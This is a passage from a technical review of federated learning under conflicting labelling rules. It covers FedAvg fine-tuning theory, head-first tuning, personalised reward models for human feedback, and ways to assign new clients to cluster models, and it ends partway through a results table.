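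A group that likes glasses and a group that dislikes them give the same feature opposite signs, and a private head can correct for that. If a third group judges faces by hairstyle, the network needs another feature. A large network usually has room for it, but if only a few clients use the feature, only their data train it. If there is no room, the private part would have to include earlier layers, and the drawback is that more parameters must then be fitted to each client's data.

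### Why FedAvg can learn good features despite a poor classifier

Fine-tuning a FedAvg model often works well, even though FedAvg shares the head and conflicting labels could therefore ruin its features. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, explain this for the same linear model, with heads $w_i$ that differ between clients. Taking several local steps per round does part of what FedRep does by design.

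In the first local step, each client's copy of the head moves towards the client's own labelling rule. Under the theorem's conditions, this one step makes the copy approximately proportional to the client's true head, expressed in terms of the current features. From the second step on, the client trains the features with a head that suits its labels. Because the clients' heads point in many different directions, the averaged features improve in all of them. Collins and colleagues prove that with two or more local steps, the distance between the learned and the true features shrinks exponentially over the rounds.

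With only one local step, every client updates the features with the same shared head $w_t$. If $\beta$ is the step size and the hats mark the current estimate of $B$, the server's new features are

$$\hat B_{t+1}=\hat B_t\,(I-\beta w_tw_t^\top)+\beta B\,\bar w\,w_t^\top.$$

This formula depends on the clients' rules only through their average $\bar w$, so the features can improve in just one direction. If the rules cancel out, $\bar w$ is zero and the data provide no information about the features. Collins and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one-step training removes at most 30% of the initial distance to the true features, however many rounds it runs.

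In a simulation with 40 clients, 100 inputs and five features, training with one local step per round converged to a stationary point of the average loss but did not find the true features. FedAvg with two local steps found the features but did not reach a stationary point. After fine-tuning on a new client, FedAvg's model had a smaller error than the one-step model. The local steps cause client drift, which makes the global model a worse predictor, but they also make it a better starting point for fine-tuning. The theorem even requires the clients' heads to differ in every direction, so at least two clients must use each feature differently.

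The theory assumes that clients know their exact gradients and that the model is linear. Collins and colleagues also trained neural networks on CIFAR-100. With the same total number of local steps, FedAvg with 50 steps per round learned features that adapted to unseen classes much better than features learned with one step per round. But the clients differed in the classes they held, not in how they labelled them, so the experiment does not test whether a deep network still learns useful features when clients' labels conflict.

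### Tuning the output layer first

Fine-tuning a whole network can damage good features. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, call this federated feature distortion and measure it as the average distance between an input's features before and after a client fine-tunes. On DomainNet, a dataset of the same kinds of objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, larger distortion was associated with a larger loss of accuracy on other clients' data.

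Distortion happens because the global head is initially wrong for the client. If the client swaps the labels 1 and 7, its first gradient steps reduce the error partly by moving the features of 1s towards those of 7s, when exchanging two rows of the head would have been enough. The remedy is to train only the head until it fits the client's labels, and then train the whole network. By then, little error remains to change the features.

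Chen and colleagues trained a global model with FedAvg, then had each client fine-tune it for 15 epochs. The table gives each fine-tuned model's accuracy on its own client's test data, then on the other clients' test data.

| Dataset | How clients differ | Whole network | Head first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | One type of image corruption per client | 54.5% / 44.2% | 63.6% / 55.4% |
| Digit5 | Digits from different sources | 91.2% / 67.9% | 91.2% / 82.8% |
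| DomainNet | Styles of picture | 64.9% / 42.5% | 68.5% / 57.5% |
| CelebA | Misleading correlations in photographs of faces | 90.6% / 73.8% | 93.2% / 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very uneven label frequencies | 87.2% / 16.7% | 90.2% / 17.7% |

Tuning the head first preserved 10 to 15 points of accuracy on other clients' data in the first four rows, without reducing local accuracy. It made almost no difference when the clients had very uneven labels, because both kinds of tuned model did badly on classes that were rare locally. Using smaller learning rates, penalising distance from the global model and updating only some of the weights did not prevent the loss of accuracy on other clients' data. When Chen and colleagues held the clients' training loss at fixed levels, tuning the head first still gave better accuracy on other clients' data, so the gain does not come simply from fitting the local data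 less closely.

Their closest test of conflicting labels used Digit5 and flipped a share of each client's labels, with different classes affected on different clients. With 20% flipped, accuracy on other clients' data was 68.8% after tuning the whole network and 83.1% after tuning the head first. With 50% flipped, it was 56.2% and 72.3%. Local accuracy stayed near 90% for both methods. A model that follows one client's flipped labels could not score 72% on clients who had each flipped a different half of their labels. Either the clients' flips overlapped heavily or the test used unflipped labels, so the clients' labels probably conflicted less than the flip rates would imply.

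Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that, for linear models under concept shift, tuning the head first gives a loss across all clients no higher than that from one gradient step on the whole network. In their model, this can hold only if the gradient step is large enough. A head that fits one client's rule exactly is wrong for all the others. With ten clients, its average loss is $0.9\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how much clients differ, while the starting model's loss is $0.5\lambda^2$. A small step on the whole network keeps the loss near $0.5\lambda^2$. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

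### What local tuning loses

Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured models before and after local training. They trained 100 clients with FedAvg for 100 rounds, with five local epochs per round. The table gives accuracy on clients' own test data, then on all clients' test data combined.

| Data | Global model | After local training | Purely local training |
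|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes per client | 85.7% / 85.8% | 99.4% / 30.0% | 99.1% / 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 31.1% / 31.1% | 88.0% / 17.5% | 85.7% / 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10, milder label skew | 62.3% / 62.3% | 64.9% / 49.6% | 48.4% / 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10, evenly shuffled | 64.8% / 64.8% | 58.8% / 59.1% | 36.2% / 36.2% |

With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, the tuned model scores 88.0% on its client's own data. If it predicted only those two classes, it would score a fifth of that, 17.6%, on data with ten equally common classes. It actually scored 17.5%, which suggests that local training erased nearly everything the model had learned about the other eight classes. The high local accuracy is also weak evidence that collaboration helped, because the two-class task is easy and training alone scored only two points lower.

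When the data were shuffled evenly across clients, local training lowered even local accuracy by six points. All clients used the same labelling rule and had the same classes, so there was nothing to adapt to, and the local models overfitted their small datasets.

Mixing some of the global model back into each client's tuned model can recover part of the lost ability. Hussaini and colleagues had each client average its tuned parameters with the new global model after every round. With a weight of a quarter on the tuned model, the MNIST clients with two classes scored 98.8% on their own data and 88.1% on everyone's. On CIFAR-10 the same weight gave only 67.5% and 28.7%. They also ran APFL, which learns the weight. It was among the best methods with ten clients, but with 100 clients and the milder label skew on CIFAR-10 it reached only 13.5% local accuracy. They copied its settings from the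 original paper without tuning them, so this result is better evidence of APFL's sensitivity to its settings than of the accuracy it could achieve.

A similar loss occurs when the data come from different people. De Luna, Peretti and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, trained a network to recognise eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from accelerometers worn by 15 people, each treated as a client. The global model reached 81% accuracy on everyone's test data, compared with 89% for a model trained centrally. After local tuning, the clients' models scored above 80% on their own data but only 55 to 70% on everyone's. Purely local models scored 30 to 60% on everyone's data, so the tuned models had kept some of what they gained from federated training.

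De Luna and colleagues then removed one activity from each client's data and tested the models on that activity. For all 15 clients, the global model recognised the missing activity better than the client's tuned model did. They suggest that clients also keep the global model to screen for unusual activities.

This works because people agree on what counts as walking. If labelling rules conflict, the global model may also be wrong about a class missing from a client's data. Suppose a client swaps the labels 1 and 7 but has no pictures of 7s. Fine-tuning teaches the model to label a 1 as "7", but the data contain no example of the client labelling a 7 as "1". The tuned model will probably keep the majority's label for 7s, if it still recognises them at all. A private head has the same problem, since the client's data never show which inputs the client labels "1". A clustering method can solve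 it by using the client's 1s to identify its group, whose other members supply the 7s.

A client with too few labels cannot fit its own head reliably, even if it has examples of every class. A head with 512 input features and ten labels has 5,130 parameters, too many for 50 labelled images to determine. Penalising the head's distance from a shared head limits the noise, but it also pulls a minority client's predictions towards the majority's labels.

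Clustering clients before fine-tuning reduces both problems, because each client starts from a model that already follows its labelling rule. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, FedRC's cluster models kept their accuracy on held-out clients after fine-tuning, whereas FedSoft matched FedRC only on local accuracy.

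## Opposite human preferences: a direct comparison on reward models

Some experiments on human preferences treat people who compare a language model's answers as the clients. In some settings, fine-tuning worked better from a single model than from a cluster's model, even though the single model had averaged over contradictory labels.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model predicts which of two answers a person prefers. Developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of adapting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an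 ideal one.

Let $r(x,a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to question $x$. The standard model of a choice between answers $a$ and $b$, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

If $a$ scores one point more than $b$, the model predicts that people will choose $a$ 73% of the time. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change this prediction, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other one. The reward model is right about a pair if the margin is positive, and training minimises $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$.

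The input here is a question with two answers, and the label is the answer a person prefers. People with opposite tastes give opposite labels to the same input, which is concept shift. This can occur without covariate shift, because they can receive the same kinds of questions, and without label shift, because the order of the two answers can be random. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, so always giving the majority's answer disappoints almost half of them.

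### One consensus model or one model per cluster

Most federated systems for human feedback produce one language model for everyone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* compares ways to combine different groups' preferences, including the minimum, the maximum and the average, and adds a scheme that reweights groups according to how well the model has served them so far. The choice of rule affects which groups the model serves worst, but the model still gives everyone the same answers.

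FedBiscuit, from *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), clusters clients to train several reward models. It first trains each reward model for a few rounds. Each client then joins the model with the lowest loss on its data, and each model continues training on its cluster. This keeps contradictory labels apart only until the reward models vote on new pairs of answers. The server then trains one language model on the winning labels.

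A federation could instead give each person their own reward model. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether clients should fine-tune such a model from a starting point shared by all clients or from one specific to their group.

### Four groups with opposite tastes

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a pair of answers to each of 52,000 questions. Half of the pairs contrasted an elementary-level answer with a PhD-level one, and the other half contrasted a humorous answer with one that was not. Forty simulated clients formed four equal groups, one for each combination of preferences, and each client labelled 650 pairs of each kind. Each client used 1,200 of its pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

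Groups that differ in one taste disagree on half of all pairs, and groups that differ in both disagree on every pair. The clients split 20 to 20 on each kind of pair, so no single model can average more than 50% accuracy across them.

The reward model was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The clients trained it with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weight matrices unchanged and add a correction to each, the product of two much thinner matrices. The clients exchanged only these corrections. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, and each trained for 30 steps on batches of 16 pairs.

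Kim and colleagues compared the resulting FedAvg model with a model trained centrally on everyone's pooled data and with separate models trained centrally on each true group's data. Each client then fine-tuned its starting model on its own data.

| Starting model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| One centralised model | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| One centralised model per true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
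| One FedAvg model | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The FedAvg model was at the error floor, no better than guessing. After ten training steps from that model, the clients' models were two points more accurate than those that started from a model of their own group. The pooled central model also began at the floor, but the same ten steps barely improved it.

The error floor therefore limits how accurate the shared model's predictions can be, but not how useful the model is as a starting point. However, a model with 50% accuracy is not necessarily a good starting point, as the pooled model shows.

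### How a model at chance can be a good start

Kim and colleagues divide what a reward model learns into two parts. All clients need features that detect how two answers differ, for instance which is more elementary. They disagree only about which kind of answer to prefer. When the server averages their models, the shared features reinforce one another and the opposite preferences cancel.

A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let $v$ be how strongly the model responds to the difference between the answers, and let $u$ determine which kind of answer it favours. The margin is $uv$ for clients who like elementary answers and $-uv$ for those who like expert ones. The model starts with $u=0$ and $v=1$.

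In a client's first local step, $u$ moves towards that client's taste, up in one group and down in the other. The gradient for $v$ is zero, because the margin is zero whatever the value of $v$. From the second step on, the client's copy favours the right side, so a larger $v$ lowers the loss in both groups. When the server averages two equal groups, the changes in $u$ cancel but the increases in $v$ remain. A client that later fine-tunes this model needs only a small change in $u$ to get a large margin.

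With a single local step per round, $v$ would never change. Central training on the full pooled data would also leave $v$ unchanged, because the two groups' gradients for $u$ cancel before either can change $u$. This matches the linear analysis by Collins and colleagues, in which FedAvg needs at least two local steps per round to learn good features.

It also matches a test with 1, 5, 15 and 30 local steps per round, reported in the paper and in its first author's earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026). With one step, FedAvg and central training gave similar results after fine-tuning. FedAvg's advantage grew with the number of local steps, but largely disappeared when the learning rate was ten times smaller. Each client's model must therefore move some way towards that client's preferences before the server averages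 the models.

The margins also fit this explanation. The FedAvg model's average margin was $+2.38$ on pairs it got right and $-2.34$ on pairs it got wrong. The pooled model's were $+16.00$ and $-15.77$, so fine-tuning had to change the margin much more to reverse a wrong prediction.

Kim and colleagues also measured how flat the loss is around each starting model, using the gradient quotient. This is the average relative change in a parameter's gradient after one training step:

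$$\text{GQ}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left|\frac{g_j(\theta-\eta g(\theta))}{g_j(\theta)}-1\right|,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in a layer, $g$ is the client's gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. A value near zero means that the next step continues in almost the same direction, so a few steps add up. The average over layers was 0.10 for FedAvg, 0.86 for the group models and 1.14 for the pooled model.

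This is weaker evidence about the cause than the margins are. A group model that already fits 92% of pairs has tiny gradients on most of them, so small changes can look large in relative terms. It also has little left to learn, which is another reason fine-tuning hardly improves it. The quotient separates good starting models from bad ones here, but it does not predict which of the good ones will do best.

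### Unequal groups

The cancellation depends on the groups' sizes. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 clients in each of the two groups that like elementary answers and five in each of the two that like expert ones. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model scored 61.80% before fine-tuning and 61.75% after ten fine-tuning steps.

The starting accuracy is almost the best that one model can reach. Three quarters of the clients prefer elementary answers and half prefer humorous ones, so the best single model is right on 75% of the pairs that differ in difficulty and 50% of those that differ in humour, or 62.5% overall. The FedAvg model was right about 98% of the time for clients who like both elementary and humorous answers and about 10% of the time for those who like neither.

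The model's margins were far too large for a compromise between clients' preferences, averaging $-27.02$ on the pairs it got wrong. On a pair that divides clients three to one, the loss is lowest when the margin is about 1.1 for the majority and $-1.1$ for the minority. The loss on a wrong pair is at least the size of its margin, and the model got 38% of pairs wrong, so its average loss was above 10, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability.

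The first fine-tuning step raised the predicted margin on 96.74% of the wrong pairs, but ten steps corrected only 2.09% of them because the margins had so far to rise.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to a model that favours the majority, which explains the pairs on education level. But about two thirds of the wrong predictions must have been on humour, where the clients were split 20 to 20. The opposing updates evidently failed to cancel there as well, and with an even split, a majority cannot be the reason.

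To fix this, the server picked one client from each of the four groups and a fifth client at random in each round. After 200 rounds the shared model scored 54.95%, and ten local steps raised its score to 92.35%. The average margin on wrong pairs was only $-3.65$.

Training for longer worked almost as well. After 400 rounds of plain FedAvg, with the groups still unequal, the clients reached 90.55% after ten steps. Imbalance therefore delays a useful starting model more than it prevents one. If training stops early, minority clients could still get a starting model that a few local steps cannot fix.

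### Finding groups only to balance the sampling

A server usually doesn't know the groups, so it cannot sample them equally. Kim and colleagues propose FedGD, which first looks for groups and then trains a single model for everyone.

1. For the first half of the rounds, the server keeps $K$ temporary models, called experts, and one reference model. Clients start in random groups.
2. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the expert with the lowest loss on its validation data, and the server resets all experts to the reference model.
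3. In the rounds between, clients train the expert of their own group. The server samples the current groups equally and averages the returned models into the reference model.
4. Halfway through, the server fixes the groups and discards all these models.
5. For the remaining rounds, it trains one new model with equal sampling. It averages clients within each group by their amount of data, then gives every group equal weight.
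6. Each client fine-tunes this model on its own data.

Starting afresh in step 5 helps because the reference model has learned from rounds in which many clients were in the wrong group. With equal groups, continuing from the reference model gave 87.95% after ten local steps, while starting afresh gave 94.55%.

With $K=4$, FedGD recovered the unequal groups exactly. With $K=2$, it separated only elementary from expert tastes. That was enough to balance the uneven sampling, and accuracy after ten steps was 91.00%. Clustering mistakes did little harm here because clients in a mixed group don't have to keep a mixed model.

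The table gives results for all methods over 400 rounds, of which FedGD spends 200 finding the groups. Each cell gives accuracy after ten local steps, then after 80.

| Starting model | Equal groups | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapters (purely local training) | 49.95% / 58.05% | 51.30% / 58.70% |
| One centralised model | 53.70% / 55.40% | 56.90% / 62.60% |
| One centralised model per true group | 92.15% / 91.60% | 91.70% / 91.60% |
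| FedAvg | 92.45% / 94.70% | 90.55% / 93.80% |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 66.90% / 71.45% | 77.85% / 80.80% |
| Soft clustering | 62.40% / 71.30% | 75.95% / 86.20% |
| FedGD | 94.55% / 94.30% | 92.35% / 93.75% |

FedGD beats plain FedAvg by about two points after ten steps but has no advantage after 80. It is therefore mainly useful where clients can do very little local computation.

FedBiscuit's low scores are weaker evidence against clustering than they seem. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it as a method for personalised reward models and kept its original averaging rule, which weights each client's update by that client's share of all the data. With 40 clients holding equal amounts of data, five of whom take part in each round, a cluster of ten receives about 1.25 updates per round, each with a weight of 1/40. Its model therefore moves only about 3% of the way towards the clients' models,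 while the FedAvg model moves all the way. FedBiscuit also forces its clusters to be the same size, so they could not match groups of 15 and five.

### Group models trained by federated averaging

Kim's dissertation contains a fairer test of clustering, which runs ordinary FedAvg separately within each true group. These group models had the highest accuracy before fine-tuning, but the single FedAvg model overtook them after a few local steps. Clusters that the server had to discover did worse than the true groups, even when it recovered all four exactly.

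To equalise the work per client, Kim gave each group a share of the rounds in proportion to its size. With four equal groups, each group's model trained for 50 rounds and the shared model for 200. The shared model's lead could come from better features, learned from clients with opposing preferences, or from training for four times as many rounds. In practice, the groups could train at the same time, and each could have 200 rounds if its clients did four times the work.

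The group models in the later paper did not have this disadvantage, but they were trained centrally, without the local steps and averaging that seem to make the FedAvg model easy to adapt. Running FedAvg within each true group for the full 200 rounds would distinguish between these explanations.

The dissertation also tests unequal groups, with a different result. Two groups had five clients each and two had 15 each, but Kim chose them so that 20 clients were still on each side of both questions of taste. Fine-tuning from the single model still gave the best results. How evenly clients divide on each question probably matters more than how many belong to each combination of tastes.

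### Real annotators

Kim and colleagues also used 144,502 comparisons in which 34 real annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts. Nobody knows which groups, if any, these annotators form. Fine-tuning took 240 steps this time, and the last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy across annotators.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After 240 steps | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adapters (purely local training) | 51.24% | 54.59% | 7.66 |
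| One centralised model | 58.06% | 61.00% | 6.69 |
| FedAvg | 60.82% | 63.00% | 9.10 |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 59.12% | 57.06% | 5.77 |
| Soft clustering | 60.88% | 57.00% | 9.07 |
| FedGD | 60.59% | 64.41% | 6.79 |

FedGD got 24 more of the 1,700 test pairs right than FedAvg, based on a single training run. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test pairs alone, so the difference could easily be chance. Both methods were clearly more accurate than the two clustering methods, whose accuracy fell during fine-tuning.

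Most of the spread across annotators may be noise, because each annotator has only 50 test pairs. If all of them had a true accuracy of 63%, their measured scores would still have a standard deviation of about seven points.

These annotators disagree far less sharply than the simulated clients. A single model was right 60.82% of the time before any fine-tuning, which would be impossible if the annotators formed equal groups with opposite preferences. So training separate models would remove little disagreement, and each model would learn from fewer people.

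Another small study of the same summaries points the same way. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 annotators into two clusters by learned descriptions of their tastes. One model for all 21 was right on 52.1% of pairs, and the two cluster models were right on 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are so close to the 50% expected from guessing that they give little evidence either way.

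A larger network made more difference than the choice of method. With Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, FedAvg reached 71.47% after fine-tuning and FedGD reached 72.35%. FedAvg had scored 71.29% before fine-tuning, so its clients gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on their own labels.

### How many labels a client needs

The simulated clients had 1,200 labelled pairs each, far more than most people would provide. If fine-tuning used the same batches of 16 as training, even ten steps would take 160 pairs. The experiments varied the number of steps, which measures computation, and did not test how well a client with 20 labels would do.

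A client without labels gains nothing from a shared model with 50% accuracy. Group models don't help this client either, because it cannot tell which one to use. A model chosen at random from the four would agree with the client's preferences on half of all pairs on average.

When a client has only a few labels, however, group models may have a large advantage. Suppose the group models are right on 92% of both kinds of pair, with independent errors. If a client labels three pairs of each kind and uses the majority result for each, it identifies its side on one question with 98% probability and its full group with 96%. Six labels could then be enough to get a model with about 92% accuracy, if the client's preferences match those of one of the groups.

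The simulated preferences were also simple. Two questions of style with two sides each give four groups, and the two answers in each pair differed mainly in one aspect of style. Ten such questions would give 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. Starting every client from one shared model avoids this problem, but each client would then have to learn its side on all ten questions from its own labels.

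### Shared reward features with a weight for each person

Barreto and colleagues address this problem with central training. They assume that people judge answers by the same criteria but weigh them differently, so that person $h$'s reward is

$$r_h(x,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,a).$$

A shared network outputs the reward features $\phi_k$, and each person has their own weights $w_{hk}$. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, two features with weights of $+1$ or $-1$ would be enough for all four groups. FedRep trains this same structure, a private output layer on shared features, without pooling data.

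Each training comparison carries an anonymous ID for the person who made it, so the network can learn features and personal weights together. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted. This is a logistic regression with $d$ unknowns, which has no poor local optima and works with few examples.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible combinations of tastes. They trained Gemma 1.1 2B on about 60,000 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new people. With 32 learned features and ten labelled pairs from each person, the model was about 70% accurate. Accuracy rose slightly with more labels and hardly fell when people's tastes became more diverse.

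For comparison, they trained a reward model without the numbers that identify people, then fitted its last layer to each new person. The fitting did not improve the model. Kim and colleagues' pooled model failed in a similar way, and both results suggest that training on comparisons from different people mixed together does not produce features for the things they disagree about. FedAvg avoids the problem without identifying numbers because each client trains locally on only one person's labels.

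The method can also steer a language model without retraining it. Language models generated up to 40 answers to each question, and the person's reward model selected the best one. People preferred this answer to the one selected by a shared reward model more often than the reverse, and the advantage grew with the number of answers.

A bound by Barreto and colleagues indicates whose labels to collect. With $m$ people and $n$ comparisons from each, the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new people is, for large $m$, at most of order

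$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per person reduce only the first term. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person, although such data give little information about any one person's weights.

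### Inferring preferences from examples in context

Another approach uses no personal weights. A transformer can read a few of a person's past choices in its input and predict the next one without further training. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, giving each ten labelled pairs, and neither did better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

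Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained transformers specifically for this task in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They found that the models adapted well to new people whose tastes resembled those in the training data and badly to others. In a simulation, GPT-2, a small language model, was right 92.5% of the time for people with similar tastes to the training data and 69.4% of the time for the others.

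Their remedy is to record how long each choice took. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one answer and slowly when the two are close, so the time carries information about the strength of a preference that a single choice lacks. In the standard model of such decisions, the difference between the two scores is

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b)=\frac12\cdot\frac{\mathbb E[z]}{\mathbb E[t]},$$

where $z$ is $+1$ if the person chooses $a$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $t$ is the response time in suitable units. With response times, the accuracy for people with unfamiliar tastes rose from 69.4% to 87.5%. In data from 42 people who chose between foods, the gain with 16 examples was from 63.1% to 70.5%.

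Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting in context to unfamiliar people is impossible from choices alone. Their proof covers a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, which must recover a person's weights with one fixed linear map. But enough choices do show how strong a preference is, because a person who prefers $a$ only slightly will sometimes choose $b$. Logistic regression can use this, so Barreto and colleagues' method can fit a new person's weights without response times.

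## Clients that arrive later or change their labelling rule

A new client benefits from a set of group models only if it can find the one that matches its labelling rule. An existing client has the same problem when its rule changes, because its old group's model then gives it wrong labels.

### Why unlabelled data cannot identify a labelling rule

Suppose groups A and B see the same kinds of scan and give opposite labels to some of them. A new clinic has scans but no labels yet. Any method that assigns it from the scans alone receives the same kind of data whichever group the clinic belongs to, so its choices have the same distribution in both cases:

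$$P(\text{assign to A}\mid\text{clinic follows A})+P(\text{assign to B}\mid\text{clinic follows B})=1.$$

If the groups are equally large, every method is right half the time on average. If group A makes up 70% of clinics, sending every newcomer to A's model is right for 70% of them, and the error rate is the same as the best single model's. Group models therefore have no advantage over a single model for a newcomer without labelled data.

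Unlabelled data help only if the inputs are related to the rule, as in the earlier example of groups that mostly use different scanners.

### How many labels a new client needs

Suppose two groups each label every input consistently but disagree on a fraction $q$ of inputs. A client that labels $n$ randomly chosen examples sees no disputed input with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

The table assumes that the two groups are the same size, that their models are perfectly accurate, and that a newcomer picks a model at random if it sees no disputed input. One disputed input is therefore enough to identify the newcomer's group. The extra error is the share of inputs that the newcomer's model gets wrong, averaged over all newcomers.

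| Inputs the groups dispute | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing one | Extra error with no labels | Extra error with 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 14 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 59 | 2.5% | 0.90% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | 0.41% |

Rules that differ on few inputs are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error. With 20 labels, the average extra error stays below 1% whatever the share $q$ of inputs on which the rules differ. This error is unevenly spread, since at $q=5\%$ about 18% of newcomers get the wrong model and the others have no extra error.

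A client can use fewer labels if it chooses which examples to label. It runs all $K$ models on its unlabelled data and labels an input on which they disagree. If the models are perfect, each such label rules out at least one of them, so $K-1$ labels are enough. Real models also disagree because they make mistakes. If the labelling rules differ on 1% of inputs and each model errs on 5%, most disagreements come from mistakes, and the client needs several labels to see which model is right more often.

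### Assigning clients by a summary of their data

FLUX, a method by Fenoglio and colleagues, clusters clients by a short statistical summary of their data and uses part of that summary to assign new clients to a cluster.

1. The clients train one model with FedAvg for at least three rounds, until its accuracy levels off.
2. Each client passes its data through all but the last layer and reduces the output to ten numbers per example, using the same projection as every other client.
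3. It calculates the mean and variance of these ten numbers, once over all its data and once for each label. With ten labels this gives 220 numbers, about 0.35% of the size of the smallest network in the experiments.
4. The server groups the summaries with a density-based algorithm and trains one model per cluster.
5. A new client without labels sends only the 20 numbers calculated over all its data. The server gives it the model of the cluster with the nearest average.

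During training, the averages for each label reveal conflicting labelling rules, as in FLAMECHE. A client that arrives without labels cannot calculate these averages, and the 20 numbers it can still calculate are the same for two groups with the same inputs, apart from sampling noise.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested FLUX with ten clients and eight levels of severity for each kind of shift. They tested the assignment of newcomers under every kind except concept shift, which they describe as unsolvable without labels. The table gives average accuracy on MNIST.

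| What differs between clients | FedAvg | FLUX, correct cluster given | FLUX, cluster chosen from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and colour of all images | 77.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Label frequency | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Look of some classes | 87.0% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| Labelling rule | 66.8% | 85.1% | not tested |

Where the inputs show which cluster a client belongs to, choosing the cluster from unlabelled data lowers accuracy by less than two points. The paper's overall MNIST figure for newcomers, 94.0%, is higher than the 92.5% for clients with a known cluster because it averages only the first three rows, while the 92.5% also includes the harder fourth row.

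FLUX's accuracy was lowest under concept shift partly because of the experiment's design. Each client independently shuffled the labels of up to eight classes. Shuffling just four classes allows 24 different orders, so most of the ten clients probably had a unique labelling rule and no other client to share a model with.

### Matching summaries in every round

FLUX clusters clients once, so it does not notice later changes. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, remove the fixed clusters. In their method, FEROMA, every client sends a new summary, or profile, in each round. The server compares client $k$'s current profile $d_k$ with the profile $d_j$ that each client $j$ sent in the previous round, and calculates the weights

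$$w_{kj}=\frac{e^{-\lVert d_k-d_j\rVert}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert d_k-d_l\rVert}}.$$

The server weights the previous round's models by how close their profiles are to client $k$'s. It drops weights below a threshold, rescales the rest to add up to one, and sends the client the weighted average. Suppose three earlier profiles are at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 from the client's. The weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, so with a threshold of 0.1 the client starts from the average of the two nearest models. If the client's labelling rule changes, its profile changes too, and the server sends it an average of models from clients that followed the new rule in the previous round.

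Clients calculate their profiles from random halves of their data and add noise for differential privacy, with $\varepsilon=10$. This protection is weak, because one record can change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 22,000. Stricter privacy makes matching harder. In one test with conflicting labels, accuracy fell from 80.1% without noise to 74.2% with $\varepsilon=1$.

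After training, a newcomer without labels receives the model of the client whose final profile is nearest to its own. For concept shift, Li and colleagues give each newcomer 20 labelled examples per class, which it uses only to choose a model. On MNIST, this gave 78 to 85% accuracy, compared with 88 to 90% when the right model was known. On CIFAR-100 with medium severity, it gave 22.9%, compared with 35.6%, although the newcomer had 2,000 labelled images.

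These losses are too large to come from a lack of information. If two rules differ on two of MNIST's ten classes, 200 labelled images include about 40 that the rules label differently, far more than a client needs to tell the rules apart. The matching probably fails because a profile reduces the labels to feature averages, which are noisy with 20 images per class and depend on a network trained for only a few rounds. The newcomer could instead compare the candidate models' losses on its labelled images, as IFCA clients do, though it would have to download the models.

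Li and colleagues also tested data that change during training. The next table gives MNIST accuracy for 20 clients whose data changed with medium severity every two rounds over 20 rounds.

| Method | Rotation and colour change | Labelling rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.7% | 65.0% |
| CFL | 80.9% | 67.3% |
| APFL | 71.4% | 91.6% |
| FedDrift | 54.5% | 89.7% |
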